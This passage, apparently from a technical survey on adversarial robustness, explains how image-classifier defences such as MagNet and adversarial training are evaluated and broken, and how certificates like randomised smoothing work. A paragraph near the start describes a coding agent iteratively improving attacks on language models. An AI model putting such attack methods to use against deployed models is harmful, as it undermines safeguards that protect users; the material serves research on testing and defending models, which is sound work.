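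These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the benchmark's collection of logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, covers models from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 3.7, which are far behind those available in late 2026. The results still help readers judge how much evidence an agent's failure gives that a defence is robust. Suppose an agent breaks 21% of breakable defences, and a reader thinks there is a 90% chance that a new defence is breakable. If the agent fails, that chance falls only to about 88%. If the agent instead breaks 75% of breakable defences, its failure lowers the chance to about 69%. A reader interpreting an agent's failed attack therefore needs to know how often the same agent succeeds on similar defences that are known to be breakable.

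An agent's successes are easier to check, but Carlini and colleagues caution that they may have used simplified versions of some defences or poor settings. Breaking an implementation in the benchmark therefore does not prove that the defence fails in its best form.

*Claudini* (2026) used a coding agent to improve attacks on language models. The agent repeatedly revised existing attack algorithms, tested each version and kept the improvements, and the resulting attacks outperformed the published ones. The researchers argue that new defences should at least withstand attacks developed this way. This kind of research is relatively easy to automate because existing attacks give the agent a good starting point and a numerical score shows whether each revision helped.

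The proposal makes sense for image defences too. A designer who has the code ready can give it to an agent before publication, at much less cost than hiring an expert, and an agent that reads the code of a dummy-class defence may notice how it translates the outputs. But the results would be a poor basis for a leaderboard, because they depend on the model, its instructions and how long it runs, and a newer model may break a defence that the current one could not. If two defences were tested against different agents, the one with the higher remaining accuracy may have been tested against the weaker attacker. Rerunning every saved attack program on both defences, and combining the results image by image, removes part of that difference.

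## Testing other distances and other kinds of change

A defence can resist every strong attack in one norm and still have adversarial examples that are small in another. In the two-pixel model, the target class starts 5 logits behind, and changing the pixels by δ₁ and δ₂ closes the gap by 3δ₁ + 4δ₂. The nearest adversarial change depends on how the tester measures distance:

| Norm minimised | Change | L1 size | L2 size | L∞ size |
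|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | (0, 1.25) | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| L2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| L∞ | (5/7, 5/7) | 1.43 | 1.01 | 0.71 |

L1 distance adds the sizes of the changes to the two pixels, so the smallest successful attack changes only the second pixel, which has more effect. L∞ distance counts only the largest change, so the smallest successful attack changes both pixels by the same amount.

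Suppose a designer claims robustness up to an L1 size of 1.3. The Carlini–Wagner L2 attack returns the change (0.6, 0.8), which has an L1 size of 1.4 and so does not contradict the claim. A tester who ran only this attack would miss the change (0, 1.25), which also causes a misclassification and refutes the claim because its L1 size is only 1.25.

The mismatch between L∞ and L2 limits grows with the number of pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an L∞ limit of 8/255 allows an L2 change of 1.74 if every value moves by the full amount. But an L2 change of just over 0.031 can exceed the limit if it falls on a single value. Perfect robustness at 8/255 in L∞ therefore guarantees robustness in L2 only up to a negligible distance of 0.031.

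### The elastic-net attack

Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, adapted the Carlini–Wagner attack to look for changes that are small in L1. Their elastic-net attack keeps the same logit penalty f and minimises

c · f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²,

with every pixel between 0 and 1. If β is 0, this is the Carlini–Wagner attack. A larger β concentrates the change on fewer pixels. In the two-pixel model, with c high enough for the attack to succeed, the best change moves from (0.6, 0.8) at β = 0 to (0.4, 0.95) at β = 2.5 and reaches (0, 1.25) at β = 7.5.

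The L1 term has a kink at zero, so ordinary gradient descent rarely leaves a pixel exactly as it was. The elastic-net attack therefore adds a shrinking step. After each gradient step on the Carlini–Wagner objective, it restores the original value of any pixel that has changed by β or less. It moves every other pixel back towards its original value by β and clips the result to the valid range. With β = 0.01, a change of 0.008 is removed and a change of 0.05 becomes 0.04.

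Chen and colleagues also tried the tanh substitution with the L1 term added. On MNIST, raising β from 0 to 0.01 only reduced the mean L1 size from 22.46 to 22.27, whereas with the shrinking step the same change reduced it from 22.63 to 13.56. They attributed the difference to the kink in the L1 term, but the two versions also weighted that term differently. The standard shrinking step subtracts β times the step size, while theirs subtracts β itself. At their starting step size of 0.01, β = 0.01 therefore acts like a weight of 1 in the objective, 100 times the weight in the tanh version. Testers who copy β from one implementation to another need to check which convention each uses.

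These are the mean sizes for random targets on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, where all three attacks always succeeded:

| Attack | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative gradient sign | 33.3 | 0.68 | 0.018 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 13.6 | 0.39 | 0.044 |
| Elastic-net, keeping the smallest L1 result | 6.1 | 0.61 | 0.17 |

Each attack finds the smallest changes in the norm it was designed for and clearly larger ones in the others. Using the Carlini–Wagner attack to measure L1 robustness would overstate the distance more than twofold here and almost sixfold on ImageNet, where the mean L1 size was 232.2 for that attack and 40.9 for the L1 attack.

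### MagNet

The elastic-net attack proved useful against MagNet, a defence that had withstood Carlini–Wagner examples at every confidence level its designers tried. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) proposed protecting a classifier without retraining it or using adversarial examples. The defence relies on autoencoders, networks that compress a picture and then rebuild it. Because they train only on ordinary pictures, they should rebuild those well and other pictures badly.

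MagNet has two parts:

- The detector compares a picture with its rebuilt version and rejects it if they differ too much. On CIFAR-10, further detectors compare the classifier's probabilities for the two versions.
- The reformer rebuilds every picture that passes, and the classifier sees only the rebuilt version.

Each part makes up for the other's weakness. Low-confidence Carlini–Wagner examples are close to ordinary pictures, so the detector misses them, but rebuilding usually removes the attacker's changes. High-confidence examples survive rebuilding but look unusual enough for the detector to catch. Neither part works at its best for a range of κ between these two cases.

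Meng and Chen counted an outcome as correct if MagNet either rejected the altered picture or classified it correctly. Against L2 Carlini–Wagner examples made on the classifier without MagNet, MagNet was correct 99.5% of the time on MNIST and 93.7% on CIFAR-10. They then varied κ, and MagNet stayed above 99% on MNIST for κ from 0 to 40 and above 80% on CIFAR-10 for κ from 0 to 100. Adding MagNet slightly reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures, from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10.

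Meng and Chen's test of MagNet was more careful than many, and their claim was modest. They reported that an attacker who knew all of MagNet's parameters could fool the reformer every time. To defend against an attacker who knew the design but not the parameters, they trained eight different autoencoders and had MagNet pick one at random. Adversarial examples made against one autoencoder almost always succeeded when MagNet used that one, but MagNet was correct more than 90% of the time when it used another. Because it had a one-in-eight chance of picking the attacked autoencoder, its overall accuracy was about 81%, roughly seven-eighths of its accuracy with the others. The test favoured the defence, because the attack targeted one autoencoder at a time with κ = 0, the setting least likely to produce examples that transfer.

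Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, attacked many autoencoders at once. They trained 32 of their own, none of which the defender used, and minimised

‖δ‖² + c · Σⱼ f(Rⱼ(x + δ)) + d · Σⱼ max(Dⱼ(x + δ) − τⱼ, 0),

where Rⱼ is a reformer, Dⱼ a detector's score and τⱼ its threshold. They set κ to 1 and made their own detectors stricter than the defender's, rejecting 1% of ordinary pictures instead of 0.1%, so that whatever passed theirs would probably pass the real ones too. The attack reached random targets 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. MagNet raised the mean L2 distance from 1.64 to 2.25 and from 0.30 to 0.45.

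That attack used knowledge of the design, so MagNet's claim against oblivious attackers still stood. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, tested it by making elastic-net examples on the undefended classifier, without taking MagNet into account. These are the best success rates over all the settings they tried, with the mean L2 size of the successful examples:

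| Attack | MNIST: success | L2 size | CIFAR-10: success | L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 10% | 1.48 | 52% | 0.13 |
| Elastic-net | 90.2% | 2.80 | 79.8% | 0.81 |

The elastic-net changes were about twice as large in L2 as the Carlini–Wagner changes on MNIST and six times as large on CIFAR-10, so the attacks were not compared at equal sizes. On MNIST, size alone doesn't explain the gap in success, because raising κ also makes the Carlini–Wagner changes larger, yet that attack's success rate never exceeded 10%. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to the shrinking step, which removes changes to pixels that matter little for the attack. The question can't be settled from their published L1 sizes, because the MNIST figure for the elastic-net attack, 0.43, is smaller than its L2 size, which is mathematically impossible.

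Lu and colleagues trained their own copies of MagNet and could not reproduce its best published results, although Meng had helped them understand the training. Their CIFAR-10 copy let through 52% of Carlini–Wagner examples at the worst κ, compared with fewer than 20% for the original. The comparison between the attacks is still informative because both were tested on the same copy, but the original might have stopped more examples from both.

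They also tried to strengthen MagNet. On MNIST, two extra detectors and much larger autoencoders still let through up to 66.3% of elastic-net examples. On CIFAR-10, larger autoencoders stopped more Carlini–Wagner examples than the default ones, but the elastic-net attack's best success rate rose from 79.8% to 93.7%. A designer who compared the two versions using only the Carlini–Wagner attack would have picked the one weaker against L1 changes.

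### What adversarial training protects against

Adversarial training has a much better record than MagNet under attacks designed for it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe it as a contest between an attacker and a trainer. If θ stands for the network's weights, L for its loss and S for the set of allowed changes, training looks for the weights that

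minimise, over θ, the average over pictures x with label y of max{L(θ, x + δ, y) : δ in S}.

The maximum is the attacker's problem and the minimum is the trainer's. For each batch of pictures, the procedure is:

1. Start from a random point within the limit around each picture.
2. Take several gradient steps that raise the loss, returning to the allowed region after each one.
3. Update the weights to lower the loss on the resulting pictures.

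On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used an L∞ limit of 0.3 and 40 steps of size 0.01. On CIFAR-10, they used a limit of 8/255 and seven steps of size 2/255.

Step 3 treats the altered pictures as fixed, although the worst pictures change whenever the weights do. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is smooth and the attacker finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for neural networks, but the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training. To see whether the attacker was missing much worse examples, the researchers restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The searches ended in many different places but reached nearly the same loss. The researchers concluded that other gradient attacks were unlikely to do much better.

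Small networks that could learn the ordinary task assigned every picture to the same class after adversarial training. Training against a one-step attack also failed when the limit on the size of the change was large, because the network learned to recognise the narrow range of examples that attack produces.

Under the strongest attacks the researchers tried, accuracy was 89.3% on MNIST and 45.8% on CIFAR-10. Later attacks have confirmed this robustness, since even AutoAttack lowered the CIFAR-10 accuracy only slightly.

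But the training objective covers only the changes in S, so nothing rewards the network for resisting others. On MNIST, accuracy drops sharply just beyond the training limit of 0.3. Mądry and colleagues also attacked the MNIST network in L2 and reported fairly good accuracy at a distance of 4.5. They used a gradient attack, and Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, later found that training against L∞ attacks on MNIST masks the gradients that attacks in other norms need.

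Rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 is a simple defence that shows how this can happen. Most pixels in MNIST are almost black or almost white, so rounding cancels nearly every change of up to 0.3. But a change of just over 0.5 flips a pixel completely, and nine such changes have an L2 size of only about 1.5. The gradient of rounding is also zero almost everywhere, so a gradient attack in L2 would find no adversarial examples. A network that learned something similar would be very robust in L∞ and fragile in L2 and L1, but would appear robust in all three when tested with gradient attacks.

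*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) lists other weaknesses that researchers reported in Mądry's MNIST model in several earlier papers. These include vulnerability to adding a constant to every pixel, rotating the picture by 20 degrees before the attack, and flipping just five random pixels.

### Elastic-net attacks on Mądry's model

Mądry and colleagues invited others to attack their MNIST model, with a limit of 0.3 on the change to any pixel. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped the limit. They made adversarial examples that fooled three undefended networks at once, then tried them on the defended one. These are their untargeted results:

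| Attack | Success | L1 size | L2 size | L∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 10 | 4.9% | 23.2 | 1.70 | 0.42 |
| Elastic-net, κ = 10 | 39.9% | 19.2 | 2.64 | 0.80 |
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 50 | 99.1% | 78.7 | 5.60 | 0.94 |
| Elastic-net, κ = 50 | 99.6% | 57.7 | 5.84 | 1.00 |
| Random-start gradient sign, limit 0.8 | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.27 | 0.80 |

These averages all exceed 0.3 in L∞, so the results don't refute the original claim. Sharma and Chen questioned the limit itself, and concluded that L∞ alone is a poor measure of visible distortion. The elastic-net examples with κ = 10 look like slightly damaged digits, while the gradient-sign examples are full of noise, even though both have the same L∞ size.

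Mądry and colleagues did not answer this test in their paper, but they dismissed another group's reported accuracy at a limit of 0.7 because an attacker with that limit could turn every picture grey. This objection is strong against the gradient-sign attack with a limit of 0.8, but weaker against the elastic-net attack with κ = 10, whose total change is equivalent to moving about 24 of the 784 pixels by 0.8 each. At κ = 50 the total is equivalent to completely flipping 58 pixels, and it is less clear that people would still read the digit correctly. Sharma and Chen judged the pictures by eye and did not ask other people to label them. The 39.9% is therefore better evidence of a weakness than the 99.6%.

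Raising the training limit doesn't solve the problem. When Sharma and Chen retrained the model with a limit of 0.4 or above, its accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 98.16% to about 11%, which is no better than giving every picture the same answer.

### Training against several norms

A defence can also cover more kinds of change by training on several at once. Chen and colleagues tried this on a small scale by adding 9,000 adversarial digits to the training set. Training on Carlini–Wagner examples raised the mean L1 size of the elastic-net attack's changes from 14.1 to 15.5, and training on elastic-net examples raised it to 17.0. Some of the benefit carried over between norms, but both attacks still succeeded every time.

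Tramèr and Boneh proved that, for some data, no classifier can resist two kinds of change at once. In their simplest case, each input has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature usually equals the label. Each weak feature is the label times a small number η, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.02, a single weak feature is nearly useless for predicting the label, but the sum of all of them has the same sign as the label 97.7% of the time.

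One attacker has an L∞ limit of 2η, or 0.04. That is enough to shift every weak feature to the values typical of the opposite label, but it hardly affects the strong feature. The other attacker has an L1 limit of 2, which is enough to flip the strong feature but not to shift 10,000 weak ones that far.

After the L∞ attack, an input labelled +1 has a strong feature that points to +1 and weak features that point to −1. An input labelled −1 looks exactly the same after the L1 attack, which flips its strong feature to +1 and leaves its weak features pointing to −1. The classifier has to give both inputs the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong. The mirror-image pair causes the same problem, so the average error over the two attacks is at least 50%, which is no better than always answering +1.

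Tramèr and Boneh caution that real data is far more complicated and that such proofs need not mean adversarial examples are inevitable. Their experiments still found a trade-off on real pictures, though a milder one. They trained networks either on every kind of adversarial example at once or on whichever kind was worst for each picture. These networks' error rates were usually 5 to 10 percentage points higher than those of networks trained against one kind of change.

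MNIST was the exception. A network trained against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks appeared robust to all three when tested with gradient-based attacks, but gradient-free attacks cut its accuracy to 52%. It had learned to resist L∞ changes and to mask its gradients in the other norms. The training attacks were reasonably strong, so using adversarial training does not rule out gradient masking.

The L1 training also needed a new attack. The steepest step in L1 changes only one pixel, so an attack that follows it needs many steps. Tramèr and Boneh's version, SLIDE, selects a chosen share of the pixels, those with the largest gradients, and changes them by equal amounts. It then projects the total change back within the L1 limit. A tester who adapts L∞ code to L1 by replacing only the final projection may therefore get a much weaker attack than expected.

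*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) compares another training method with Tramèr and Boneh's and notes that they do not mention restarting their attacks, so restarts might lower their figures. Its comparison also omits restarts, to match their procedure, so restarts might lower the other method's figures too.

Testers should combine results from several norms picture by picture, as they would for several attacks in one norm, because an attacker can choose the norm for each picture. Tramèr and Boneh point out that combining a classifier that is robust in L2 with one that is robust in L∞ may produce a classifier that resists neither kind of change.

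An attacker might also combine part of the L2 budget with part of the L∞ budget. In the two-pixel model, half of the smallest L2 change closes 2.5 logits of the gap and half of the smallest L∞ change closes the other 2.5. The combination only just reaches the boundary, as either full change would, so mixing gives the attacker no advantage. Tramèr and Boneh prove this for any linear classifier and any pair of these norms, and their CIFAR-10 networks behaved the same way. However, mixing pixel changes with rotations did make the attack stronger.

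### Rotations and other changes that norms describe badly

Suppose a digit 1 is a white line one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall on a black background. Shifting it one pixel sideways changes 40 pixels by the full amount, so the L2 size of the change is 6.3 and the L∞ size is 1. Both are several times what the Carlini–Wagner attack needs on an undefended digit classifier, yet the digit looks the same. No sensible limit in either norm would include this shift, so a model could be robust to every change within the limit and still misclassify the shifted digit.

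Testing shifts and rotations is fairly easy because they have few settings. There are 49 ways to shift a picture by up to three pixels in each direction, including not shifting it. Combining them with 31 angles gives 1,519 versions, and a tester can run the model on all of them. This needs no gradients, so gradient masking can't affect the result. If the threat model also allows pixel changes, the tester should run a pixel attack starting from the few versions on which the model does worst.

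Training against L∞ changes doesn't reliably protect a model from rotations and shifts, and has sometimes made models more vulnerable to rotations. Tramèr and Boneh explain why using a version of their simple data with the features arranged in a grid. A model that resists L∞ changes has to rely on the strong feature, and a small shift can hide that feature among the weak ones. A model can resist shifts by ignoring every place where the strong feature might land, but it then depends on the weak features, which L∞ changes can reverse. If the strong feature can move to N places, a model's average error over the two attacks is at least 50% minus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

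More flexible spatial attacks move each pixel separately by a small distance, so the picture bends slightly instead of rotating as a whole. They have too many settings to try one by one, so they need an optimiser, which can fail to find an adversarial image even when one exists. Other attacks alter colours or the coefficients that JPEG compression uses.

### Attacks the designer did not foresee

Designers can train against each new family of changes, so testing a model on a long list of attacks doesn't by itself show how it will do against the next one. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) separate the attacks used in the test from those the designer knew about. If the two sets are the same, the designer had full knowledge. If the designer knew only some of the test attacks, the rest are unforeseen. If the sets don't overlap, the designer had no useful knowledge,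 as when a model trained against faint noise faces a visible patch.

A kind of change used to choose the model doesn't count as unforeseen, even if it wasn't used in training. For example, a designer who trains only on L∞ attacks but picks the best of ten models by their accuracy on rotated pictures can't count rotations as unforeseen.

Dai and colleagues tested 16 defended models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. The attacks included norm-bounded changes, bending, recolouring, JPEG-based changes and changes limited by a neural network's measure of how different two pictures are. To compare easy and hard attacks fairly, they divided each model's accuracy under an attack by the best model's accuracy under that attack. For example, if a model scores 57% on one attack and 30% on another, and the best score on both is 60%, its ratios are 95% and 50%, which gives an average of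 72.5% and a worst case of 50%. The best scores are estimates because they come from adversarially trained models, and a better training method would lower every model's ratio.

They also measure how fast accuracy changes between attacks of similar difficulty. If a model trained at an L2 limit of 0.50 loses much of its accuracy at 0.51, it has probably overfitted to the training limit.

Average robustness had improved, but every model did worse than random guessing against the worst of the attacks. This is possible because an attacker with a good target can make a model wrong almost every time, while a random guess is right some of the time whatever the attacker does. The result also depends on how large a change the strongest attacks were allowed to make, since any model fails if the limit is large enough. The pattern across models is more informative than the comparison with guessing, because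 it shows that a good average did not protect a model from complete failure on some attacks.

The problem was still open in 2026. *Auto-ART* found a gap of 23.5 percentage points between the average and worst-case robustness of leading models across several kinds of change, and ranks worst-case robustness as the most important unsolved problem in the field. It also describes a 2025 method by Dai and others that keeps retraining a model as new attacks appear and helps it stay resistant to earlier ones. The designers tested this method on more than 100 combinations, but it does not guarantee robustness to kinds of change outside its training.

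### When the change alters the right answer

Robust accuracy assumes that the correct label stays the same for every change within the limit. If the limit is too large, some changes will alter the correct label, and a model can score well by wrongly keeping its original prediction.

Suppose an attacker can turn a handwritten 3 into an 8 by making ten black pixels white, a change with an L2 size of about 3.2. A model that is robust up to 3.5 around the original must classify the 8 as a 3, and a standard test will count that answer as a success. If the 8 is also in the test set, no classifier can be robust around both pictures at any limit above 1.6, because the allowed regions overlap and a picture in the overlap would need both labels. An L∞ limit of 0.3 avoids the problem in this case, because each of the ten pixels has to change by 1.

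Greater resistance to small changes can make a model less sensitive to changes that matter. In Tramèr and Boneh's example, a classifier has to ignore the weak features to resist L∞ changes, although together those features give the right answer 97.7% of the time. If the strong feature is right only 95% of the time, the classifier is ignoring evidence that is more accurate than the feature it relies on.

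In their L2 tests on MNIST, Mądry and colleagues observed that the changes at a distance of 4.5 were large enough to confuse people, yet they still counted the original label as correct. Part of the model's apparent robustness there was probably masking, and part may have come from keeping the original label after the digit had changed. The opposite error is possible too. In one of Sharma and Chen's examples, a gradient attack with a large limit seemed to turn a 1 into a 3, though they weren't sure. If people would read the result as a 3, a model that classifies it as a 3 is right, and the attack hasn't succeeded.

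The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a picture on which the model's answer changes, so it can't detect when a model ignores real changes. To find that flaw, a tester has to look for pictures on which the answer stays the same when it should change. One way is to move each picture towards the nearest picture of another class, stopping at the claimed limit, then ask people to label the results and compare their labels with the model's.

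## What a proof of robustness adds

A defence that resists a strong attack may still fail against a better one. A certificate proves that no change to the input within a stated limit alters the model's answer, so it covers every attack that stays within that limit, including attacks nobody has invented. This guarantee doesn't depend on step sizes, gradients or what the attacker knows.

The two-pixel model is simple enough to certify by hand. The original class leads by 5 logits, and the lead shrinks by at most 5 per unit of L2 distance, so no change shorter than 1 can close it. The Carlini–Wagner attack finds an adversarial example at a distance of exactly 1, so the lower bound from the proof equals the upper bound from the attack. On real networks, the two bounds are usually far apart.

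*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) stresses that being robust and being certifiable are different properties. An adversarially trained network may be very hard to fool even though nobody can prove it. A linear classifier is trivial to certify, but its certificates may cover only tiny perturbations. Certified accuracy counts only test inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose certificates reach the stated perturbation limit.

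### Randomised smoothing

The most widely used way to certify large networks is randomised smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the version that researchers now treat as standard. It wraps an existing network, the base classifier, in a new one that answers with whichever class the base classifier gives most often on noisy copies of the picture. To certify a picture, the tester does the following:

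1. Make 100 copies, adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Run the base classifier on them and note the most common class.
2. Make 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often the base classifier gives that class.
3. From the count, compute p, a lower bound on the true probability of that class. The calculation allows at most a 0.1% chance that the true probability is below p.
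4. If p is above 0.5, return the class with a certified L2 radius of σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16, when p is 0.99, and about 0.64 when p is 0.90. The formula holds for any base classifier, whatever its design.

The proof looks for the base classifier that would make the vote change fastest. Moving the picture by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d, and the old and new clouds overlap. The worst base classifier consistent with the vote has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement, with all its wrong answers on the far side. Its probability of giving the original class falls to

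Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).

With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, this is 0.91 at a distance of 0.5, 0.63 at a distance of 1, and one half at 1.16. Any other base classifier with the same p does at least as well.

Sampling makes the radius smaller. If 990 of 1,000 copies agree, the lower bound is about 0.976 and the radius is 0.99. If 99,000 of 100,000 agree, the radius is 1.145. The radius also has a ceiling, because even a unanimous vote can't prove that p is 1. With σ = 0.5, the ceiling is about 1.23 for 1,000 copies and 1.91 for 100,000, so using 100 times as many copies raises it by only about half.

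Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 picture and 110 seconds to certify one from ImageNet. At that rate, the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures take about 42 hours. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) cuts the time by a factor of nearly ten by approximating the network as linear around each picture. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to estimate the vote in a single pass, then uses conformal calibration to convert the estimate into a cautious lower bound. Conformal calibration normally limits the error rate over inputs like those in a calibration set, which is weaker than a guarantee for each picture, so anyone quoting such a certificate should check which guarantee it gives.

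The 0.1% chance of error applies to each run. Over 10,000 pictures, that means at most ten false certificates on average, which hardly affects certified accuracy. But if a tester certifies each picture several times and keeps the largest radius, the stated error rate no longer holds.

In everyday use, the smoothed classifier needs far fewer copies, because it only has to identify the winning class. With 100 copies per ImageNet picture, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, and the classifier abstained on 12% of pictures. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. The ordinary certificate doesn't rule out attacks that force the classifier to abstain. A change just short of the certified radius can't make another class win, but it may bring the vote so close to a tie that the classifier abstains.

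The tester also has to choose σ. A larger σ allows larger certified radii, but the added noise hides more of the picture. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, measured this on CIFAR-10 using a base classifier that first removes the noise with a diffusion model. With σ = 0.25, certified accuracy was 57.0% at an L2 distance of 0.5 and zero at a distance of 1. With σ = 1, it was 32.2% at 0.5 and 19.3% at 1.

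The new method picks σ separately for each picture. A second smoothed model selects σ and certifies that the selection would stay the same for nearby pictures, and the final radius is the smaller of the two models' radii. This beat the best earlier method of its kind at most distances, but a fixed σ of 0.5 did better at distances of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.25. The new method improves on that fixed setting at larger distances. At 1.75, for example, the fixed setting certified nothing and the new method certified 8.8%.

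### Bounds passed from layer to layer

Deterministic methods have no sampling error. The simplest, interval bound propagation, starts from the range of values each pixel can take within the limit. It computes the range of every unit in the first layer, uses those ranges to bound the second layer, and continues layer by layer to the logits. If the predicted class's lowest possible logit exceeds the highest possible logit of every other class, the certificate holds.

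The bounds loosen because interval propagation treats units as if they varied independently. Suppose two pixels each lie between 0.4 and 0.6. One unit computes their sum, another computes the first minus the second, and the next layer adds the two results. The total is always twice the first pixel, so it lies between 0.8 and 1.2. Interval propagation instead adds the range of the sum, 0.8 to 1.2, to the range of the difference, −0.2 to 0.2, which gives 0.6 to 1.4. That range is twice as wide as the true one because it combines the largest sum, which needs the second pixel at 0.6, with the largest difference, which needs it at 0.4. Later layers can add more impossible combinations. Researchers therefore train networks to keep these ranges narrow, or use slower methods that track some of the relations between units.

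Another approach bounds how fast the logits can change with the input, anywhere in the input space. If moving the input by a distance d never moves the list of logits by more than L·d, then L is a Lipschitz constant of the network. When the top two logits differ by m, no L2 change shorter than m/(√2·L) can alter the answer. The √2 appears because the smallest change that closes the gap lowers the top logit and raises the second by the same amount. For logits of 5 and 3 with L = 1, the certified radius is about 1.41.

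Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a valid L, but usually one much larger than necessary. If each of ten layers can double a distance, the product is 1,024 and the radius in the example drops to 0.0014. The real network may stretch distances far less, since successive layers rarely stretch the same direction most. Designers avoid this by giving every layer a constant of 1, often with orthogonal matrices, which preserve all lengths. Computing the certificate then takes a single forward pass, but training still has to produce large gaps between logits. Standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates as large as those of convolutional networks.

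Exact verification removes the looseness. Most networks use ReLU units, which pass positive values on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Once the verifier fixes which units are on and which are off, the network is linear and easy to check. But if 50 units could be on or off within the allowed perturbation, there are up to 2⁵⁰ patterns, or about a million billion. Modern verifiers divide the problem into cases and dismiss as many as possible using bounds that are quick to compute. The general problem is NP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P equals NP. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues put the practical limit at about 100,000 activations, and only for networks whose training had made them less expressive.

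If an exact verifier finishes, it either proves robustness or returns an adversarial example. Methods that need less computation can fail to certify a robust image, so an uncertified image isn't necessarily vulnerable.

### How far certificates reach today

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the strongest recent deterministic results, from networks of up to two billion parameters trained with a Lipschitz constant of 1. The table compares its best certified accuracies with the best fixed-noise smoothing results that Sun and colleagues report. A dash means the two papers give no result at that distance.

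| L2 limit | CIFAR-10, deterministic | CIFAR-10, smoothing | ImageNet, deterministic | ImageNet, smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 81.7% | – | 41.2% | – |
| 0.42 | 55.8% | – | – | – |
| 0.5 | – | 57.0% | – | 64.4% |
| 1 | – | 28.6% | 22.4% | 52.4% |

On ImageNet, smoothing certifies more than twice as many pictures at a distance of 1, but it needs thousands of noisy copies of each picture and has a small chance of error. Results have improved considerably since 2019, when the best model trained by Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of pictures at that distance.

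Accuracy under attack is much higher than certified accuracy. At an L2 limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists an adversarially trained network from 2023 with about 85%, 28 points above the certified figure. At an L∞ limit of 8/255, the leading network scores 73.71% under attack. The best certified accuracy among 17 networks built for interval-style certificates, listed in a 2020 paper, was 29.2% at the same limit. Newer methods have probably narrowed that gap.

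For ImageNet, the RobustBench models that Bunzel studied use only an L∞ limit of 4/255. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a change within that limit can have an L2 length of up to 6.1. A smoothed classifier with σ = 1 and 10,000 noisy copies of each image can certify L2 changes only up to about 3.2, so its L2 certificates can't guarantee any prediction at that limit. The best model's accuracy under attack is 59.68%.

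These gaps may arise because the certified and attacked models are different networks, and designs that are easy to certify tend to be less accurate. The proofs may also be loose, and the attacks may have missed adversarial examples. A tester can separate the last two causes from the first by attacking the certified model itself. If a model has 57% certified accuracy and 65% accuracy under attack at the same perturbation limit, its true robust accuracy lies between those figures, and only 8% of the pictures remain undecided.

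### What the certificate leaves out

A certificate guarantees that a model's answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. If a model labels a picture of a cat as a dog, a certificate for that answer guarantees that the model will give the same wrong label to every picture within the certified distance. Certified accuracy on a test set excludes these errors because the tester has the correct labels, but a system in use has no labels to check against.

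The choice of norm also limits what a proof guarantees. An L2 radius of 1 covers changing one pixel value by the full range, 100 values by about 25 steps of brightness each, or 1,000 values by about 8 steps each. It doesn't cover the one-pixel sideways shift of a handwritten 1 described earlier, which has an L2 size of 6.3. Smoothing with other kinds of noise suits other norms. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* compiles results for CIFAR-10 in which uniform noise certified 59.4% of pictures at an L1 distance of 1, and the better of two methods with Laplace noise certified 38.8%.

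A certified radius can also be too large. The 3 in the previous section turns into an 8 at a distance of 3.2, so a certified radius of 3.5 around it would prove that the model labels that 8 as a 3.

Publishing certificates may even help an attacker, because a certificate shows which region isn't worth searching. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attack that uses certificates to guide its search. The paper reports that this attack found the smallest adversarial example 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of the change to the input by more than 10%.

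### Certificates for wrong labels

Someone who receives a picture with a certified radius of 0.5 knows that nobody changed the model's answer by moving the original picture less than 0.5. A large radius does not show that the label is right. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) showed that an attacker can move the picture well outside the radius, deep into the region of a wrong class, so that the wrong label also gets a large radius.

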